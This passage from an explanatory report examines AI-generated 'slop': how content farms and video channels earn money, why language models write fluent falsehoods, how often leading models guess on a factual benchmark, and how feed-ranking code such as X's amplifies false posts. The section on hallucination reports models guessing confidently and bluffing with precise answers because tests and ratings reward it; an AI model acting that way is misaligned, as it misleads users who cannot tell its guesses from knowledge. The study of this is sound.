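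The owners are mostly specialists in search engine optimisation, the craft of getting pages to rank highly in Google, according to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* (2025). They earn money from advertising and from selling links. Advertising requires readers, many of whom come from Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on Android phones and in Google's app. Links sell because search engines treat a link from one site to another as a kind of recommendation, so businesses pay for links that will raise their own pages in search results. A site that makes its money from links hardly needs readers, because its articles only have to make it look like a real publication to Google's software. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) links to a Next article about the business whose headline includes the phrase "notre job, c'est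 gruger Google" (our job is to con Google).

Most adverts reach these sites without anyone choosing to put them there. In programmatic advertising, software buys space on web pages automatically, with little checking of what the pages say. In October 2025 an AI-written site called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the rapper Bad Bunny. Coca-Cola is not a Super Bowl sponsor. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found adverts for Expedia, AT&T, Skechers and other well-known brands beside the story. In an earlier two-month period, it had found adverts for 141 big brands on similar sites. NewsGuard has a commercial reason to publicise the problem because it sells advertisers a list of sites to avoid, but anyone visiting the page could see the adverts.

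NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026. To be listed, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without clearly saying so, and must look to an ordinary reader like the work of human journalists. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's online tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that nobody is supervising the output, such as chatbot error messages left in the text. NewsGuard reports 300 to 500 new sites a month, but the list had only a little more than doubled in a year, which implies an average of about 130 to 150 a month. The difference is probably because the business is speeding up and because NewsGuard's new detection software is finding sites that were already there.

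Manach's count is much higher than NewsGuard's, which lists 3,006 sites in 16 languages. He had found about 4,000 sites by July 2025 and about 15,000 a year later, almost all in French. The two lists have different entry rules, and Manach has searched one language very thoroughly. If French is typical, the worldwide total must be many times NewsGuard's figure. According to Jordaan, fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, an average of more than 25 each if "most" means at least half.

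Only a small share of these sites are known to have large audiences. In April 2026, 232 of them, about 1.5% of the total, reached 23 million people in France, nearly 40% of the population, up from 15.7 million the previous October. The figures come from *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a study by GESTE, a trade body for French online publishers, with Next and the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie. The study included only sites that ranked in Google Discover's top 1,000 or that Microsoft's MSN news portal recommended, so the rest may well have some readers. Visitors looked at only a third as many pages as they do on traditional news sites and spent less time on each, so a visitor to an AI site is probably worth less to advertisers.

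NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers. Whoever funds those sites presumably does not mind if they earn nothing from advertising.

### Who pays for the videos

Google, which owns YouTube, pays channels in YouTube's partner programme a share of advertising income, based on how many people watch their videos and see the adverts. To qualify, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing over the past year, not counting Shorts. If viewers watch half of a ten-minute video on average, that takes 48,000 views. A new maker works unpaid until then, which is one reason Rusnok's automatic channel, with five subscribers, had no prospect of an income.

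AI-made videos can earn money on YouTube if they follow certain rules (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). YouTube's payment programme excludes mass-produced and repetitive content. In July 2026 YouTube listed three kinds of content that can stop a channel getting paid, and described the list as a clarification of existing rules (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*).

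TikTok has two schemes for paying creators. Its Creator Rewards Programme pays them broadly by how well their videos perform, and TikTok Pulse gives them a share of the income from adverts placed next to the top 4% of videos, ranked by a score TikTok does not publish. Both TikTok and YouTube have moved away from paying for raw views. *Why Content Creation Is No Longer Easy Money* (luxurylife, 2026) describes how they now take account of how long people watch and whether the material is original. As a result, two videos with a million views each can earn very different sums.

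Meta pays for a wider range of posts. Facebook's current scheme, which it began rolling out in July 2025, also covers photos, text posts and stories, which are even cheaper to make than video. An earlier version had already attracted AI content. Koebler (2024) found in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. These people had learned how to do this from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram, so some people were evidently making money by teaching it.

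Some accounts seem to be building an audience before making money from it. "America's Honor", a Facebook account that began posting in July 2026, had more than 113,000 followers by October. In one of its videos, an AI-generated soldier talks about his mother's grief, and viewers who support veterans are asked to follow the account. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop*, regards such accounts as content farms, though it is unclear what America's Honor earns.

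Only the platforms know how much of their money goes to unreliable channels. Science Feedback, whose fact-checkers measured misinformation on six platforms, asked all six for payment records in January 2026 and had received no reply when it published its report. It instead used adverts as a sign that a YouTube channel was earning money. It selected channels that had posted at least two false or misleading items and were large and active enough to qualify for payment, then counted a channel as monetised if at least three of its last ten videos carried adverts. By this test, 83 of 103 low-credibility channels (81%) were earning money, compared with 100 of 111 high-credibility ones (90%).

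The method probably overstates both figures, because YouTube can also run adverts on channels that receive no share of the income. Since this applies to both groups, the comparison between them is more informative than either number. If YouTube reliably stopped paying channels that repeatedly post falsehoods, the gap would be far wider than nine points. The channels come from the project's four European countries, and Science Feedback did not choose them for their use of AI, so the 81% applies to unreliable channels in general, not to slop channels specifically.

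On Facebook, Science Feedback found 11 of 51 low-credibility accounts (22%) and 73 of 144 high-credibility accounts (51%) on the lists of monetized accounts that Facebook publishes for advertisers. The true percentages are probably higher, because the lists cover only some kinds of video advertising and Facebook was replacing the schemes behind them at the time. Facebook seems to discriminate more than YouTube between low- and high-credibility accounts.

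Chang instead earned money through TikTok Shop, where viewers can buy a product through a link in a video and the video's maker earns a commission. Chang claims to have made $67,420 from the liver advert. Rosabella's founder says the company paid its creators more than $400,000 in one month. These claims are hard to trust because Chang's appeared in the titles of videos teaching the method, and Rosabella used its own to recruit.

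In February 2026 a competitor, Humann, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that it coached creators through a private chat group to make hundreds of TikTok adverts, many of them with AI-generated doctors who made unfounded medical claims. Ambrosia argues that Humann has not plausibly shown that the company induced what independent creators did. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts.

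Garilao, by contrast, has nothing to sell. His best month was May 2025, when he earned $9,000 after adding characters from "Italian brainrot", a craze for AI-generated creatures such as a shark in trainers. According to NPR, that was more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he could expect after graduating. It would cover only a modest share of a year's living costs in New York, which helps to explain why so much of this work happens in poorer countries.

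### How many views cover the cost

A video breaks even when the income from its views matches what it cost to make:

views needed = 1,000 × cost per video ÷ income per 1,000 views

If a maker pays a presenter $26 and earns $2 for every 1,000 views, the video needs 13,000 views to cover the presenter's fee. If AI makes the whole video for $1, 500 views are enough to cover the cost.

The $2 rate is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. *YouTube Earnings* (Moraru, 2026) uses $4 as a rule of thumb, but it appears on a public relations trade site and is hardly authoritative. Garilao's figures suggest a much lower rate for his kind of video. Even if he had earned $9,000 every month for two years, his $216,000 from nearly 500 million views would come to about 43 cents per 1,000. His real average is probably lower, although some of the views may date from before YouTube began paying him. At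 the other extreme, Chang's claimed $67,420 from 1.3 million views comes to about $52 per 1,000.

| Cost per video | At 43 cents per 1,000 views (Garilao, generous estimate) | At $2 (assumed) | At $4 (Moraru) | At $52 (Chang, claimed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2,300 views | 500 | 250 | 19 |
| $26 | 60,000 | 13,000 | 6,500 | 500 |
| $100 | 230,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 1,900 |

The last column describes one very successful advert, and most supplement videos presumably do far worse. Still, it may explain why people use AI doctors to sell supplements instead of making cat cartoons.

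Makers care about the average earnings across all their videos. Three videos as popular as William's, with 474,000 views each, would get 1.42 million views in total. At $2 per 1,000 views they would earn $2,844, enough to pay a presenter $26 for each of 109 videos. The other 106 could earn nothing, so it makes sense to produce dozens of nearly identical videos about the same few politicians.

The costs go beyond the presenter. Someone has to write or at least prompt the scripts, edit the footage and run the channels, and the software needs a subscription. No published figure covers all these costs for the Virelox network. If the full cost were $100 a video, the same three hits would pay for only 28 videos. Garilao's main cost is his own time. A local starting salary below $9,000 a year is less than $4.50 an hour, so a clip that takes two hours to make costs him at most $9 in wages he might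 have earned elsewhere. At 43 cents per 1,000 views, about 21,000 views would cover that.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the whole network's earnings. At $2 per 1,000 views, 45 million views are worth $90,000, or about $18,000 a month over the roughly five months that Riddance was watching. At $4, it would be $36,000 a month. Tani writes that an organisation with that many viral videos can make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. The lower end looks realistic, but reaching $100,000 a month would take a rate of about $11 per 1,000 views, which may be possible for political videos with American viewers but would need evidence. If Chan really has a team of more than 50 and these channels were its only income, $36,000 a month would leave about $700 per person before other expenses.

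Makers also have to allow for losing a channel. YouTube has terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). If half of a maker's videos disappear before they earn anything, the rest need twice as many views each to cover the cost of them all. This is a serious problem if each video costs $26 to make, but a minor one if it costs $1.

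Half an hour of fact-checking by a researcher paid $25 an hour adds $12.50 to the cost of a video. If the video otherwise costs $1 to make and earns $2 per 1,000 views, this raises the number of views needed to break even from 500 to 6,750. The payment formula includes no reward for accuracy.

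## How false statements get in and why they sound certain

Few makers of slop check what their tools produce, so they usually publish any false statements in the script. Many come from the language model that wrote the script. Others come from the title, the pictures, a copied video, or a person who wanted to lie.

### How a model writes a fluent falsehood

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones. The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a program adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text.

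Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "The town's hot springs opened to the public in". Its training text contains thousands of sentences like this one, so it puts a high probability on a year, most likely one from the nineteenth or twentieth century. The history of this particular town may be on one web page or none. The probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so the model produces some year, and the sentence reads as smoothly as it would with the right one. The model learns grammar and tone from all of its training text but a particular fact only from the few pages that mention it, so it writes just as fluently when it lacks the fact.

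In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

They also prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given sentence is true. Anyone can use a language model as a judge by counting a sentence as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that hardly ever wrote false sentences would make a good judge. So where no judge could do well, because nothing in the training text reveals the answer, the model must write a good many false sentences. Leaving out two correction terms, the relationship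 is

share of false sentences written ≥ 2 × share of sentences misjudged,

where half of the sentences to be judged are true and half are false. The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays) and when the model's probabilities are about right on average. If a model misjudges 10% of birthday sentences, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

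A related result is that, for facts with no pattern behind them, a model's error rate should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. The reasoning builds on a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, based on the idea that when many items appear only once in a sample, many others have probably not appeared at all. By this rule, a video about Napoleon is less likely to contain errors than an article on little-known attractions in rural Tasmania.

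Both results apply to the model as pretraining leaves it. Companies then train it further, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, blame the remaining guessing on the usual tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 25% sure gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average (0.25 − 0.75), and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

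Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. The paper also claims that models have no way to estimate what they don't know, which is probably too strong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that when they give an answer an 80% probability, it is right about 80% of the time. It also cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, but the proof doesn't imply any particular rate, and the rates of current models differ enormously.

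### How often models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis puts thousands of hard factual questions to each model, in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The model has no web access or other tools, and its instructions are to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test had 6,000 questions at first and now has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. What the company calls the hallucination rate is

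incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

In November 2026, OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October figures of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

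Astra's 59% is its guessing rate, which is easily misread as the share of its answers that are false. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) was 67, so it was wrong on 12% of all questions. Its guessing rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 57%. The same arithmetic fills most of the gaps in the table below. Astra came second to Fable in accuracy, so its share of correct answers must lie between Opus's and Fable's.

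| Model | Correct answers | Guessing rate on the questions it missed | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4% to 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

A script contains only what the model stated, so the useful error rate for slop is the share of the model's given answers that were wrong. Leaving partly correct answers aside, that share was about 21% for Opus, 13% for Fable and 4% for Argon. Argon got the fewest questions right, but someone making videos or articles who cared about accuracy might well choose it.

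The ranking that buyers see gives AI companies little reason to reduce guessing. In Artificial Analysis's overall index, correct answers on this test count for 10% of the score and avoiding guesses for 5%. The 55-point gap between Astra and Argon on avoiding guesses is therefore worth less than 3 points out of 100, and Astra came second in the whole index. This is better than the usual scoring, which doesn't penalize guessing, but companies have easier ways to improve their rank.

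Producers of slop may well use cheaper models than these. GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much as Astra, had a guessing rate of 55%, so a cheaper model does not necessarily guess more often. But it will usually know less, and so have more occasions to guess. In the 2025 tests by Jackson and colleagues, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low guessing rate for its time, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. A ten-minute script is roughly 2,000 tokens, which cost 2 cents on Sol and 8 cents on Astra, not counting any tokens the model uses to reason beforehand. A site that publishes 1,000 articles of that length a day would save $60 a day by using Sol.

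These figures don't measure the error rate of ordinary videos. That rate could be lower, because the test questions are harder than most scripts require and a model that searches the web can look things up. It could also be higher, because the test encourages the model to hold back when it is unsure. In contrast, someone who asks for "ten hidden hot springs in Tasmania" wants ten, and a list of three followed by an admission that the model doesn't know any others would make a poor article.

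### One script with thirty claims

Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a script. Suppose a script makes 30 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 45%.

| Chance that each claim is right | Scripts with at least one error | Errors per 100 scripts |
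|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 150 |
| 98% | 45% | 60 |
| 99% | 26% | 30 |
| 99.5% | 14% | 15 |

Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, job and date of death wrong together. If errors always came in threes, the 30 claims would behave like 10 independent ones, and only 18% of scripts would contain an error (1 − 0.98^10). Each of those scripts would have at least three errors, and the total would still be 60 per 100 scripts.

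Checking only some of the claims would greatly reduce the chance of an error. Suppose 10 of the 30 claims are names, dates, figures and quotations, each 95% likely to be right, and the other 20 are common knowledge, each 99.5% likely to be right. The average is still 98%, and the chance of at least one error is 46%. Checking the 10 risky claims and correcting every mistake lowers that chance to about 10%, and takes ten minutes at one minute a claim.

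Software can do some of this checking for pennies. When a model has no information about something, it tends to give a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use this inconsistency to detect hallucinations. A maker could have a program ask the model for every date in a script five times and flag those that vary. This would miss errors that the model repeats consistently, such as popular myths, and it wouldn't help with makers who don't care whether their scripts are accurate.

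### Errors from the script, the title and the pictures

A chatbot's inventions are easiest to spot when a question has one known answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but wrong, and none gave the right year. One placed the degree at Harvard and another at MIT. The TikTok series *Chloe VS History*, in which a realistic AI presenter visits the past, probably has the same problem on a larger scale. Its scripts are AI-written, and viewers have complained of historical mistakes, according to Kapwing. Its maker, Jonathan Laramy, told Sky News that rival channels have "mistakes left, right, and center". Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association warns that AI fills gaps in the historical record with patterns from its training data, which can introduce stereotypes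 as well as mistakes.

Some falsehoods may come from the request given to the model. Tani (2026), in *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, describes AI-narrated videos announcing that General Motors and Ford were closing plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades. Other videos claimed that Costco was closing its stores and Shell its petrol stations. Anyone who fills in the template "Famous company leaves California" from a list of famous companies will eventually pick one that wasn't there to begin with. A model asked for a script about the closure will often write one that repeats the false premise. Outsiders can't tell whether the falsehood came from the model or the person who made the request, and that person may not know either.

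A false claim about store closures is harder to spot when the company does have stores to close. In January 2026 President Trump posted two clips from a YouTube channel, @MeganWright62, which said that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. Walmart was not doing this, but it does have stores there, so only the closures had to be made up.

A video's title can be false even when the material in the video is true. New York Reports, the pro-Trump channel with Felmon's old host, published a video called "Governor of California SHOCKED as Wells Fargo LEAVES to Florida Taking 16 Billion". Tani found that it combined local news about a branch closing in Iowa with a Bloomberg article about a large new office in South Florida. The thumbnail attributed an obscene line to Governor Newsom that nothing in the video supported. The video had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments. Another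 video, which drew 200,000 views, had a title about JP Morgan leaving New York "For Good!" The bank had cut staff in the city but still has its world headquarters there.

Fact-checking the script would not have caught these errors, because they were in the titles. Makers choose titles to get clicks, and they can do it without reading the script. More people also see a false title than watch the video, since only some of those who scroll past it press play.

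AI-generated video can add invented details to a real event. The US captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and DFRLab found a channel dramatising the capture with AI-generated footage. A viewer who knew the news would have had no reason to doubt the basic story, and might have taken every detail in the footage as a record of what happened.

Pictures can also contradict a harmless script. Under TikTok's #preschoollearning tag, Kapwing found a counting lesson with *Sesame Street* characters in which the numbers do not match the cookies on the screen. Probably one tool produced the voice, another produced the animation, and nobody checked that they matched. An adult would notice the mismatch at once, but a two-year-old can't without the counting skills the lesson is supposed to teach.

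### Copies and deliberate lies

Copying spreads a single error across several channels. Two of the channels in the DFRLab study, whose Russian names mean "Word Power 360" and "Top Stories Now", used identical thumbnails, and some videos on the first still carried the second's branding. If a network posts a video with a false claim on five channels, anyone who searches for the story to check it may find the other four copies, which look like independent confirmation. AI rewriting makes this worse because the copies no longer share the same wording.

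Other makers invent things knowingly. The investigative site Indicator followed 26 YouTube channels that used false claims and AI-generated material to profit from the trial of the music producer Sean "Diddy" Combs. One of them, Pak Gov Update, had posted amateurish videos about pensions in Pakistan, the most popular of which had 18,000 views. It then switched to Combs and put invented celebrity quotations on its thumbnails. A video titled "Jay-Z Breaks His Silence on Diddy Controversy" showed the rapper in tears with the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said. The video had 113,000 views and consisted of nearly 30 minutes of news clips and AI narration, with nothing new from him. Across the 26 channels, about 900 videos on Combs drew nearly 70 million views in a year.

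Videos of AI "doctors" selling remedies can mix deliberate falsehoods with claims their makers may believe. "Dr. Isabela Navarro", the white-coated figure who recommended honey for testosterone, does not exist, and whoever made her must have known that. The claim about honey might have come from a model, another video or the maker, who might even have believed it. Harry Chang's liver advert is a clearer case, because Chang deliberately changed the remedy's supposed origin. Fact-checkers can usually show that a statement is false but not where the falsehood came from, so it is safer to call most slop of this kind misinformation and to keep "disinformation" for cases like the invented quotations.

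### Real war news with invented attacks

The 26 channels in the DFRLab study mixed accurate news with invented events, such as the destruction of Mykolaiv's port. They also reported strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów, though there is no credible evidence that they happened. A Russian attack on Poland, a NATO member, could start a much larger war, but the channels described it in the same tone they used for a round of talks.

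Iryna Adam and Eto Buziashvili, who wrote the study, inferred from several signs that the channels belonged together. Channels shared near-identical videos, and most had "news", "report" or "fact" in their names, in English or Russian. Eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. The only disclosure of AI use was the label YouTube adds to machine-dubbed translations. No single sign proves common ownership, since unrelated makers copy one another's videos and follow the same headlines, but the simultaneous pauses are hard to explain otherwise. When the study came out in March 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still active, and new ones with the same features had appeared.

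The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views and nearly two million subscribers between them. Lifetime views include everything a channel has ever posted, so the total is not a count of views of AI-generated war news. Some of the channels are much older than the network's activity, which began in the summer of 2025, and the oldest dates from 2007. Adam and Buziashvili think the older accounts started out as ordinary channels and may have become content farms in 2025.

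One channel accounts for more than a billion of the 1.8 billion views, and the study doesn't include the channel's age or how many of its views came after mid-2025. The total is roughly right if the channel is new, but if it is one of the older accounts, most of the total could have nothing to do with AI. The number of false items is also unknown, because the study includes examples but no count.

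When most of a channel's reports are accurate, a viewer who checks only a few can easily miss the false ones. Suppose one video in ten contains an invented event and a careful viewer checks three at random before deciding whether to trust the channel. The chance that none of the three contains an invention is 0.9^3, or 73%. Adam and Buziashvili argue that the accurate coverage builds credibility that makes the inventions more persuasive. That is plausible, but they studied the channels, not whether viewers believed the inventions.

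### Why it still sounds certain

The cues people use to judge a news report mostly reflect the effort that went into it. Before generative AI, effort and accuracy tended to go together. A studio with a desk, a presenter and a graphics department was expensive, and an organisation that could afford one usually employed editors and had a reputation to lose. Five of DFRLab's channels show a desk and a presenter but have no editors. Some channel banners contain garbled lettering, which reveals the use of AI, but viewers seldom look at the banner.

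Steady narration also used to be some sign that the speaker was sure of the facts, because a reporter who is unsure of a figure may hesitate, add "reportedly" or ask the newsroom before going on air. A speech generator reads aloud the text it is given, and nothing in that text marks the claims that the language model guessed, so it reads the strikes on Rzeszów in the same even voice as the weather.

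Exact numbers are perhaps the most misleading cue, because a precise claim sounds as if somebody had looked it up, but a precise guess is more likely to be wrong than a vague one. Someone who knows nothing about a birthday has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the season, 1 in 12 of guessing the month and 1 in 365 of guessing the day. Kalai and colleagues point out that models tend to bluff with precise answers, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The "16 Billion" in the Wells Fargo title presumably made that claim sound researched too.

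A named source has much the same effect. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a passage from a news article that credits Michael Oppenheimer, a real climate scientist at Princeton, with comparing climate change to steroids. All three annotators marked the attribution as inaccurate. The name, university and neat comparison are what a reader would expect in a genuine quotation.

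Shaib and colleagues' main contribution is a taxonomy that separates these qualities. They asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology what makes a text slop, and grouped the answers under three headings. Information utility covers density (how much the text tells the reader for its length) and relevance. Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias. Style quality covers structure, coherence and tone, including repetition and needlessly difficult words. A text can do well under one heading and badly under another. For example, the Mykolaiv report was relevant, coherent and neutral in tone, and its only serious fault was that it described an event that had not happened.

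The team then had professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search questions, some written by AI and some by people. The copy-editors said whether each text was slop and highlighted its faults. In the short answers, which averaged 55 words, factual errors and poor structure were the best predictors of the label "slop". In the news articles, which averaged 871 words, irrelevance, thin content, bias, incoherence and the wrong tone predicted the label. Factual errors did not significantly predict it there.

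The editors may have missed many of the false statements in the long articles, or they may have noticed them but used the word "slop" only for bad writing. The study cannot show which, and its evidence is weak because it relied on three editors who agreed little better than chance on which texts were slop. They agreed much more often on whether a text contained a factual error, mainly because they usually agreed that it did not. All three had at least 15 years' experience, and in the trial round they spent 10 to 15 minutes on each article.

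## How recommendation and search systems spread it

An account with no followers can reach millions of people with low-quality AI content, because most feeds now include posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. A recommendation system picks these posts by predicting how each viewer will react to them. The details are easiest to see on X, which has released much of its code, while TikTok and YouTube describe their systems only in general terms.

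### From upload to wide release

Short-video feeds usually show a new upload to a small trial audience first, perhaps a few hundred people. The software records how long they watch and whether they like, share, comment on or swipe past the video. If the video does well compared with other new ones, the software shows it to a larger group and repeats the test. Most uploads stop at an early stage. Outsiders don't know the size of the first group or how well a video must do to advance.

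X's feed seems to have no separate trial, judging by the notes that X (2026) published with the May version of its code. Each post competes for a place whenever someone opens the app. The software looks up what this person has recently liked, replied to and shared. It gathers recent posts from the accounts they follow, and searches everyone else's posts for ones that match their history. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the 2025 version started with about 1,700 posts each time and dropped any older than 48 hours. A model then estimates the chance that this person will react to each remaining post in various ways, and the software adds the estimates up:

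score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights reflect how much the platform values each reaction. After some adjustments to the scores, the highest-scoring posts fill the feed. In the 2025 version, for example, the default setting multiplied scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow.

The May version predicts 15 reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, watching a video, following the author and "dwell", which means pausing on a post. Four are negative (marking a post "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting) and lower the score. None of the 15 concerns whether the post is true. A false post loses points only if the software predicts that the viewer will react badly to it, and a viewer who would believe it has no reason to. A reply saying "this is fake" still counts in the post's favour.

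X's code contains 13 annotations that Grok, X's language model, can attach to a post, according to Bekavac and Mayer. Some mark gore, spam or low quality, and one is a "slop score", but none marks falsehood. The code doesn't define slop, because Grok assigns the score and passes on only the result. The annotations are off by default in the released code, and outsiders can't see whether X has turned them on.

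### What the weights reward

In the 2023 version of X's code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X lowered the reply weight to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. The table applies both reply weights to two invented posts about a supermarket chain, keeping the repost and like weights at their 2023 values.

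| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story that the chain is closing | 8% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Accurate report on the chain's results | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.083 | 0.040 |

The false story scores higher under both weights, although the software predicts fewer replies to it. Because the formula adds reactions together, many quick ones can make up for a lack of slower ones. Li and Gao argue that this favours misinformation, because people tend to share it quickly and without much thought. They studied 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election and classed some by the reliability of the websites they linked to. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for low-credibility tweets and 46% for high-credibility ones.

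To test the formula, Li and Gao simulated the 2023 system and changed only the scoring rule. Adjusting the weights hardly narrowed the gap between low- and high-credibility tweets, and sometimes widened it. Holding a tweet back until the software predicted enough replies and quotations did narrow it. Li and Gao assume that replies are thoughtful, which may not be true on X. Their credibility labels also covered only 2.2% of the tweets and depended on links, so the study provides little evidence about fabricated videos posted without links.

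Ranking posts by whether users pause on them probably helps low-quality AI content more than any choice between favoring likes and favoring replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approved of the 2023 system apparently ignoring pauses, because counting them would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". X's 2026 list of ranking signals includes pauses. A viewer who pauses to work out whether a clip of an airliner spinning across a runway is real gives the same signal as one who is enjoying it.

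### Viewers with no history

Recommendation software has no history to go on for a new account, so it has to rely on what most people react to. Broadly popular material needs no particular language, knowledge or interest. The same is true of much slop, which may partly explain the high share of AI content that Kapwing found on new accounts.

The software then adapts quickly to what a user watches. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated TikTok accounts on simulated phones. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and 3 sports betting videos in their first 200. Other accounts searched for one of these topics, watched 25 of the results, and then watched only the feed videos on that topic. They got 89 videos on their topic out of 200, whether it was cooking or betting, so a subject that is rare in a new feed could become nearly half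 of it within one long session.

Kaplan and colleagues didn't test AI videos, and their accounts watched far more single-mindedly than most people do. But their method wasn't specific to cooking or betting. Someone who watches a few videos of AI doctors to the end will presumably get more of them, even without knowing that the doctors are artificial.

### Why volume pays

Some posts reach far more people than others. In the election tweets Li and Gao studied, the median tweet had 17 impressions (appearances on someone's screen) and the mean was 2,108. Among about 19,000 original tweets that they could classify by credibility, the most-viewed tenth got 98% of the impressions. When a few posts get nearly all the views and nobody can reliably predict which ones, it makes sense to post many times.

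Suppose that each upload has a 0.2% chance of taking off, and that the uploads succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success in n uploads is

1 − 0.998^n.

If each careless video independently has a 0.2% chance of catching on, the chance that at least one does is 0.4% for two uploads and about 63% for 500. Two carefully made videos would each need a 39% chance, almost 200 times as high, to match the 500 careless ones. Research and polish could hardly ever improve an unknown maker's chances that much. When a video costs about a dollar, someone can afford to make 500.

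The uploads are not really independent, though, because platforms can treat copies as a single item. If the 500 uploads were 50 videos posted ten times each, and the platform showed only one copy of each, the chance of a success would fall to about 10%. Platforms vary in how well they detect copies. The duplicate filters described in X's notes remove repeated post IDs and multiple reposts of the same post, but a clip that someone uploads again has a new ID. AI also makes it easy to vary the wording and pictures enough that two versions of a story don't match.

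Uploads also share a subject and a style, so they tend to fail together. If a maker has a 50% chance of picking a subject nobody wants, where no upload can succeed, and a 50% chance of picking one where each upload has a 0.4% chance of success, the average chance per upload is still 0.2%. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 43%. Makers can reduce this risk by covering several subjects. They can also do better than the simple formula by watching for the first success and copying it, as the channel that moved from Pakistani pensions to Sean Combs evidently did.

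Dividing uploads among many channels also helps them spread. When one feed contains several posts by the same author, X's software lowers the scores of all but one. This mildly penalizes posting in volume, but it doesn't affect a maker who posts the same number from 26 accounts.

### Whether AI-made falsehoods spread further

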